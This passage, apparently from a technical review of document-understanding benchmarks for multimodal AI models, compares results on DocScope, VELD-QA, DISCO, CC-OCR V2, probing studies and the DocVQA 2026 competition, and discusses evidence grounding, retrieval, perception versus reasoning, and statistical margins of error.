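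| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 17.4 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 22.6 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 68.1 | 19.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 66.8 | 9.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 29.1 | 57.5 |

GPT-5.4 did best on this measure, but 71 per cent of its correct answers still lacked a complete chain. The figure was 86 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model. But much of the shortfall comes from the boxes. More than half of each model's correct answers came with the right pages and facts, which may be enough for someone to check the answer.

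The boxes are also an inconsistent test because DocScope's prompt tells models to draw a generous box if they are unsure of the exact location. When the team supplied only the evidence pages, some models drew smaller boxes around the wrong table row. Their region scores fell because their larger boxes had sometimes covered the right row by accident.

### Evidence that the annotators did not mark

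A correct answer can also come from evidence the annotators left out. If a payment reminder on the next page includes "VAT at 20%", a model that reads the rate there would answer correctly from the document but fail DocScope's page check.

Feng and colleagues had four reviewers check 150 cases from three models for evidence that the annotations had missed. In 4 cases, the page contained necessary evidence that was unmarked. In another 16, the page supported the answer, but the marked evidence was already sufficient. Most of the other pages were only loosely related to the question.

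The team counts only the first 4 cases, or 2.7 per cent, as omissions. But the other 16 are the alternative routes that this objection is about, and together the two groups make up 13 per cent of the sample. For GPT-5.4, the two groups make up 11 of 50 cases, or 22 per cent.

About 19 per cent of GPT-5.4's correct answers had incomplete evidence pages. If 22 per cent of those answers had used valid evidence on unmarked pages, its share of complete chains would rise by about 4 points, to 33 per cent. Overlooked pages therefore don't explain most of the incomplete chains. But the review didn't cover alternative regions on the same page, such as when a number appears in both a chart and its caption. These could matter more, because the most common faults were in the boxes.

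The evidence a model cites may also differ from what it used. It could guess 20 per cent and then draw boxes around the two amounts because they fit the guess. DocScope shows whether a person can check the answer, which is valuable, but not how the model reached it. A more direct test would be to change the VAT on the invoice to £25 and see whether the model's answer changes to 5 per cent.

### Finding the page or understanding it

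VELD-QA separates finding the evidence from interpreting it by changing which pages a model receives. Besides the test without a document, it has three conditions: the model gets only the evidence pages, three pages chosen by a search program, or every page. In the last condition, the model reads documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combines its findings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the nine models.

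| Model | No document | Evidence pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

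Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, lost 18.3 points even with the right pages and only 2.6 more when it had to find them in the whole document, so its main problem was interpretation. Meta's MUSE Glimmer lost 26.1 points with the right pages and another 20.7 with the whole document, so it had almost as much trouble with the longer input as with interpretation.

These averages understate how much searching lowers scores, because every chart question comes with a single-page document. Some of the points models lost when given the evidence pages could be due to mistakes in the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and gave half credit to partly correct ones. GPT-5.5's grades largely matched, but the team doesn't report a comparison with human graders.

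The retrieval scores are not fully comparable either. The search program used for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models put 82.9 per cent of the evidence pages in its top three results, compared with 88.3 per cent for the program used for the other models.

Sourati and colleagues also looked at the 886 table and layout questions for which the search had found every evidence page. Compared with receiving the evidence pages alone, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87 per cent of these Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but gave the wrong value.

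*UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025) had earlier found the same weakness. It gave models either whole PDFs or only the evidence pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to the extra pages than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

### Misreading or bad reasoning

Researchers can separate misreading from bad reasoning by giving the model the text it should have read. VELD-QA's annotators typed out the tables behind many of its questions. When GPT-5.4 received these transcriptions along with the evidence pages, its accuracy on tables rose by 13.2 points. On tables from financial reports, it rose from 27.7 to 68.5 per cent. The transcription also shows the model which table to use, so many of its errors on these reports must have come from misreading the table or choosing the wrong one.

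*DocScope* gave four models first the evidence pages, then the locations of the relevant regions, and finally the facts from those regions. The facts produced the largest gain in accuracy for every model. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.0 per cent of the questions correctly and Ministral3-8B 78.6 per cent.

Most of the remaining errors were probably failures of reasoning, because the models no longer had to read anything from the page. But being given the facts also spared them from working out which information was relevant, so this test removes part of the reasoning too. On Harlow's invoice, a model given only "goods £500" and "VAT £100" would be less likely to divide by the total.

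In a separate analysis, Feng and colleagues sorted nearly 200 errors by the stage at which they occurred. When the model had located the evidence but extracted a wrong fact, 76.5 per cent of the errors came from misreading text, tables or graphics. When the facts were largely right but the final answer was wrong, misunderstanding the question accounted for 30.3 per cent of the errors and faulty reasoning or calculation for 27.3 per cent.

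*DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of answering the same questions. In the first, a language model answers from OCR text. In the second, a multimodal model transcribes the page and a language model answers from the transcript. In the third, a multimodal model answers directly from the image. Scores are the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer.

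| Source of questions | OCR text | Model's transcript | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 84.1 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 73.5 | 63.7 | 77.8 |
| DUDE | 51.7 | 48.8 | 49.8 |

On infographics, the model scored 14 points lower when it worked from a transcript than when it answered from the image. The transcripts must have lost information that the model could use when it had the image, such as which label belonged to which picture.

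Benkirane and colleagues conclude that OCR is more reliable for multi-page documents. The evidence is thin, because OCR led by only 2 or 3 points on DUDE and each sample had fewer than 500 questions. The multimodal models were also small or old: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*DISCO* also scores transcription separately, using edit distance divided by the length of the reference. On handwriting, OCR programs had an average error of 0.099, and multimodal models had 0.151 even with instructions written for the task. On photographs of text in several languages, the multimodal models did much better, with an error of 0.512 against 3.193 for OCR. An error above 1 means the output needed more edits than the reference has characters, usually because the system added a lot of text. With general instructions, the multimodal models' error on the photographs was 2.044, so much of their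 advantage depended on the prompt.

### Causes in the document

The five tasks in *CC-OCR V2* include transcription, question answering and locating text. Its 7,093 samples are labeled for ten factors that might cause a failure, including image quality, lighting, handwriting style, layout and language. Because a crumpled receipt may also be badly lit, *CC-OCR V2* estimates each factor's effect while holding the other factors, the task and the document type constant. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did notably worse on smeared pages and pages with stamps over the text.

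These labels describe the document, not the model's reasoning. If a stamp covers the £500 on Harlow's invoice, the labels can help explain why models fail on such pages, but they can't show whether a particular model misread the amount or divided by the wrong one. The benchmark's case studies come closer to showing this. In one type of failure, a model reads the values correctly but puts them in the wrong fields, which on Harlow's invoice would mean swapping the VAT and the price of the goods.

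Good answers did not always come with good grounding, which means pointing to the page or region that supports the answer. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Transcription | Question answering | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92.9 | 87.5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 84.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 2.6 |

Claude probably had some ability to locate the text, despite its score of 2.6. All models received the same prompts, and the team describes invalid coordinates as one of the failures. As with OCRBench v2, an unfamiliar coordinate format can ruin a score. On *DocScope*, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.9 for marking regions, although the two benchmarks measure this differently.

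### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may extract the right information from a page and still give the wrong answer. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, looked for such cases inside three open models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers. The team trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct answer from these numbers. If **h** is the list for one token, the probe calculates

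$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

The result, **z**, contains one score for "yes" and one for "no", and the answer with the higher score is the prediction. Training adjusts *W* and **b** but leaves the language model unchanged.

The questions were all yes/no, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. They covered colours and shapes, the spelling of a word, the type of a marked region on a page, and comparisons within a chart. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before and after the team trained all the layers of its language model on each task.

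| Task | Model's answers | Best probe | Answers after training | Best probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 96.6 |
| Word recognition | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 84.4 |
| Page structure | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 72.2 |

Before training, the probe was 7 to 26 points more accurate than the model's answers. On page structure, for example, the probe used the model's internal numbers to distinguish titles from tables and other regions much more accurately than the model did in its answers. The probe often worked best on the middle layers, which suggests that some of the information becomes harder to extract in later layers.

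The first comparison favours the probe, which learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples while the model had no training on the task. After the model was trained, the gap narrowed to between 4 and 16 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the model fails to use. The questions were also unusually hard because the team kept only the 22 per cent that a smaller Qwen model had answered incorrectly, so the results don't show how often this failure occurs on ordinary documents.

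A probe shows that some pattern in the model's activations correlates with the correct answer, but the model may never use that pattern. Finding information with a probe therefore does not prove that the model understands it. A good enough program could also extract the answer from the page image, even though an image cannot understand anything.

The pattern may come from the answer options rather than the page. In the word task, the wrong options were the smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". A probe could do fairly well by learning which strings look like real words, without any information about the image.

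Changing the model's internal numbers and checking whether the answer changes would better test whether the model relies on them. Kawasaki and colleagues instead trained selected layers. On each of the four tasks, the best methods trained the middle layers and left others unchanged for at least part of the training. This suggests that models can learn to better use the information in the middle layers, but not that the original model was using it.

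On DocVQA, the best of these methods raised the model's ANLS only from 0.938 to 0.949. The team could not measure the gap there because its probe needs a fixed set of answers, and DocVQA's answers are free text.

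## DocVQA 2026: one test across eight kinds of document

After leading models reached about 98 on DocVQA, its organisers built DocVQA 2026, a successor whose questions usually take several steps to answer. It has 80 validation and 160 test questions, split evenly across eight kinds of document. Annotators wrote and checked the questions. The 25 validation documents range from a single page to a 181-page report.

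The examples below are from the validation set, whose answers are public on Hugging Face.

| Kind of document | What one question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Business reports | How far Nvidia's shareholder return exceeded the Nasdaq-100's, in dollars | 2048.88 |
| Science papers | The last citation number on the page before "Related Work" | 76 |
| Slides | The last word on the page before the closing highlights | mount |
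| Science posters | The second set of columns in the bar plot that looks most like a bell curve | ARC-C |
| Maps | The number of towns between Pittsfield and Northampton on highway 109 | 7 |
| Comics | The last state visited by a man murdered outside a diner | Indiana |
| Infographics | The city illustrated with a large round object | Osaka |
| Engineering drawings | The number of insulation sleeves used | 68 |

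Some of the maps date from the 1500s, many of the drawings come from NASA's Apollo programme, and the comics are from the Golden Age of American comics. According to the competition's website (DocVQA, 2025), the organisers wanted to test whether models can understand space, follow events in time, and combine evidence from different parts of a document. About 6 per cent of the questions have no answer in the document, and the correct response to those is "Unknown".

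### The last stand on the avenue

One question uses the map of a state fair and asks for the name of the last stand on the way if a visitor walks north along the main avenue from stand 30. A model has to find number 30, work out which way is north, follow the avenue to its end, read the number of the last stand and look it up in the legend. The answer is "City of Sacramento Water Department".

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered "Main Entrance", and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered "Farm and Road Machinery". The open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had not answered after 8,192 tokens of reasoning. According to another question about what appears to be the same map, the entrance is at stand 1, so Gemini may have followed the avenue in the wrong direction. It could also have found the right stand but read the wrong line of the legend.

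The validation set has an easier version of this question whose answer is just the stand's number, 16. Giving a model both versions would show whether the legend was the problem.

### The competition

Eight teams made 20 valid submissions before the competition closed on 3 April 2026. Llabrés and colleagues separately tested several models in March, giving each the document images and the same prompt. The table shows a selection of the test results.

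| System | Correct out of 160 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, with fine-tuning | 96 | 60.00 |
| Luna, without fine-tuning | 89 | 55.63 |
| Uni-Parser Tools with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 46.25 |
| ARGUS with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 43.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 60 | 37.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 57 | 35.63 |
| ARGUS with Qwen3.5-27B | 57 | 35.63 |
| Perceive-Reason-Code with Qwen3.5-27B | 57 | 35.63 |
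| GPT-5.2 alone | 43 | 26.88 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 41 | 25.63 |
| HALLEY with Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking alone | 23 | 14.38 |

Luna, the winner, uses a parser to extract the text and layout, several multimodal models to read the document, and a final model to resolve any disagreements. It rewords the question for different models. It gives more weight to OCR evidence on pages full of text and to the stronger visual models on pages full of pictures.

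Uni-Parser Tools crops pages at a resolution suited to their content, then has the model check its own answer and try again if needed. ARGUS searches both the OCR text and the page images, and passes on either the whole document or a smaller set of evidence. HALLEY combines whole pages, OCR text and enlarged page sections.

Neither extra components nor additional training guaranteed a good result. One system that combined several agents with document search scored 6.25 per cent, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. A fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.75 per cent, while three systems that used Qwen3.5-27B without fine-tuning scored between 31.88 and 35.63 per cent.

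### One model, with and without tools

*PERCEIVE–REASON–CODE* (Sağlam, 2026) shows how much such a system can add to a model. The model writes and runs Python code, which can send any region of any page to a vision model with a question about it. Qwen3.5-27B serves as both models.

For the Nvidia question in the first table, the system found the right chart on page 76 of the report. Given the whole page, the vision model read the two returns as $978.42 and $190.57. The labels were tiny and overlapping, so the system cropped and enlarged the chart and asked again. The model then read $2,287.07 and $238.19, and the system subtracted them in Python to get 2048.88.

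*Perceive-Reason-Code* (2026), a longer account of the system, reports that Python and a separate vision call worked much better together than either did alone. Averaged over eight runs on the validation set, the full system scored 41.9 per cent. Without Python it scored 27.2, because the model could no longer crop pages or calculate in code. With Python but no separate vision call, so that page images went straight into the model's main input, it scored 22.3. With neither, it scored 20.9.

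*Perceive-Reason-Code* concludes that the obstacle was perception, not reasoning, citing a gain of about 8 points in accuracy when the 27B vision model replaced a weak one and the code-writing model stayed the same. But Sağlam also reports that upgrading the code-writing model from 4B to 27B, with the 27B vision model held fixed, raised accuracy by about 21 points. Perception clearly matters, but the code-writing model, which decides where to look, seems to matter more.

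The system's reported test scores don't agree. The official score is 35.63 per cent, but *Perceive-Reason-Code* gives 39.4 for a general version and 43.75 for the tuned version that it says won, and doesn't explain the difference. The paper also claims that the system beat Gemini and GPT-5.2 on the test set, but the scores it gives for those models match the validation scores on Hugging Face. In the official test results, the system is well ahead of GPT-5.2 and three questions behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

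### Comparing systems with models

A developer choosing a model to build on needs to know how models compare when given the same instructions and tools, and the organisers' tests of single models come closest to measuring this. A company that wants answers from its own files cares more about the result of the whole process, including any search, cropping and checking. Luna's 60 per cent is the better guide to what such a process could achieve in the spring of 2026, but it doesn't show that any single model can read these documents that well.

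The company would also need to know how much time and computation Perceive-Reason-Code takes. It averages about 13 steps per question, compared with one when the model simply receives the pages. The system is slow because most of these steps have to wait for the previous result. Its competition entry also ran several times and took a vote among the answers, which multiplied the computation.

The competition grouped entries by their total number of parameters, so a 27B model would stay in the same group whether it ran once or fifty times. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the DocVQA 2026 organisers, ask how to compare agents that use different amounts of computing. One simple improvement would be to publish the tokens or money spent per question beside each score.

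Even the single-model tests weren't identical. The organisers shrank pages to fit Qwen's input limit. On the validation set, they counted a question as failed if a service rejected the file for being too large. Several comics exceeded OpenAI's 50-megabyte limit, so GPT models' scores on comics may partly reflect that limit.

### Maps were the hardest

The validation results on Hugging Face show how four models did on each kind of document. Each score is out of 10.

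| Kind of document | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| Slides | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Business reports | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Science papers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Engineering drawings | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Comics | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Science posters | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Maps | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

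On the test set, Llabrés and colleagues also found maps difficult for nearly every system, while the best systems did well on business reports, science papers and slides. To answer questions about a map, a model must not only read place names but also follow roads and keep track of direction. When Sağlam replaced the vision model with OCR text and a search tool, the system failed every map and engineering question in all eight runs.

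Zooming in helped most on engineering drawings. Compared with an agent that could view only whole pages, Perceive-Reason-Code scored 36 points higher on engineering drawings, 30 on business reports and 19 on infographics, but only 4 on science papers and 1 on slides. The gain on maps was modest. Enlarging a map makes its labels legible, but it can also cut off the rest of a route.

Of the two 27B systems that tied at 35.63 per cent, ARGUS did better on business reports, comics, infographics, science papers and slides, and Perceive-Reason-Code did better on engineering drawings, maps and science posters. This fits their designs, because ARGUS relies heavily on searching text while Perceive-Reason-Code inspects chosen parts of an image. But each kind of document had just 20 questions, so some of the pattern could be due to chance.

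### What 160 questions can settle

If a system gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, *p* is 0.375 and *n* is 160, so the margin is 7.5 points and the range is 30 to 45 per cent.

That margin assumes the questions are independent, but a model can get questions about the same document right or wrong together. In the validation set, eight of the ten infographic questions are about one document. If the test set is similarly uneven, the true margins are wider.

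For comparing two systems, the useful questions are those that only one of them got right. If system A alone is right on *b* questions and system B alone on *c*, the difference is statistically clear when

$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}} > 1.96$$

The winning version of Luna got 36 more questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. There were at most 156 questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Even at that maximum, Luna's lead would be about 2.9 standard errors (36/√156), so it is clear however their right answers overlapped. The same is true of the lead that the two tied 27B systems have over Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which is 34 questions.

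Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 19 more questions correctly than GPT-5.4. That lead would be clear if there were at most 93 questions that only one of the two models got right. If their successes were unrelated, there would be about 70 such questions, so this ranking probably holds too, although file limits may have contributed to the gap.

The parser's benefit is less certain. Uni-Parser Tools added 14 correct answers to Gemini's total, which would be a clear gain only if the two systems differed in correctness on at most 51 questions. That is plausible because both use the same model, but the published totals don't show whether they did. HALLEY's lead of nine questions over a much larger Qwen model is also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished three questions ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 finished two ahead of GPT-5.4, but these gaps are too small to justify ranking one model above the other.

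Scores for a single kind of document are less precise. Each question is worth 5 points, and a score of 50 per cent has a margin of about 22 points. Suppose two equally good systems differ on five map questions, with one right and the other wrong each time. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the same system is right on all five, so a lead of 25 points could be luck. *OmniMapBench* (2026), which has about 2,096 checked questions on maps alone, would give a margin of about 2 points, but its questions have fixed formats such as multiple choice, so a model can gain points by guessing.

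Running each model more than once would also help. Over eight runs on the validation set, Perceive-Reason-Code reached the right answer at least once on about 69 per cent of the questions, but its average score was 42 per cent. It therefore answered at least 27 per cent of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. *LED-BENCH* runs each model three times on its engineering drawings. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck in any one run, but only more questions and documents can reduce the uncertainty from such a small sample.

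### Reasoning towards a short answer

The organisers wanted questions that require reasoning and answers exact enough for a program to mark. The answers are short, but some have to be calculated or counted, although Llabrés and colleagues describe them as directly extractable from the documents. The 2048.88 in the Nvidia question comes from a subtraction, and the 68 insulation sleeves from a count.

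The restriction limits what annotators can ask. They can ask which state a murdered man last visited, but would struggle to ask why the killer chose him, because readers could explain it in many ways. Some questions are instead difficult because the route to the answer is odd. One asks for the bullet point in the same position as the item in an earlier list that refers to the sixth element on page 4. The question tests whether a model can find its way around a report, but few people reading the report would want to know the answer.

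Exact scoring also requires careful reference answers. One question asks how much the percentage of a tuna species increased between two sets of figures, and the reference answer is "10%". That could mean 10 percentage points or a relative rise of 10 per cent, but only one value counts as correct.

At least two validation answers are misspelled: "volitale", presumably for "volatile", and "Unkown". Under the published matching rule, the correct spellings have similarities of only 0.75 and 0.86 to these answers, below the 0.9 needed for credit. Together the two questions are worth 2.5 points on the validation set, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 there. The test answers are private, so outsiders can't check them for similar mistakes.

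Llabrés and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how much of the missing 40 per cent a careful reader would get right. The annotators' checks suggest that people can answer the questions, but they do not show how often someone seeing a document for the first time would succeed. People might do much better than Luna on the fairground map and still miscount the sleeves on a crowded Apollo drawing.

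The model results are also several months old. Llabrés and colleagues say that teams have tested many more methods since the competition closed, but the competition report gives no scores for them. The leading models of late 2026 have no known DocVQA 2026 results, though they would probably do better, given the rapid recent gains on the chart test Chartography.
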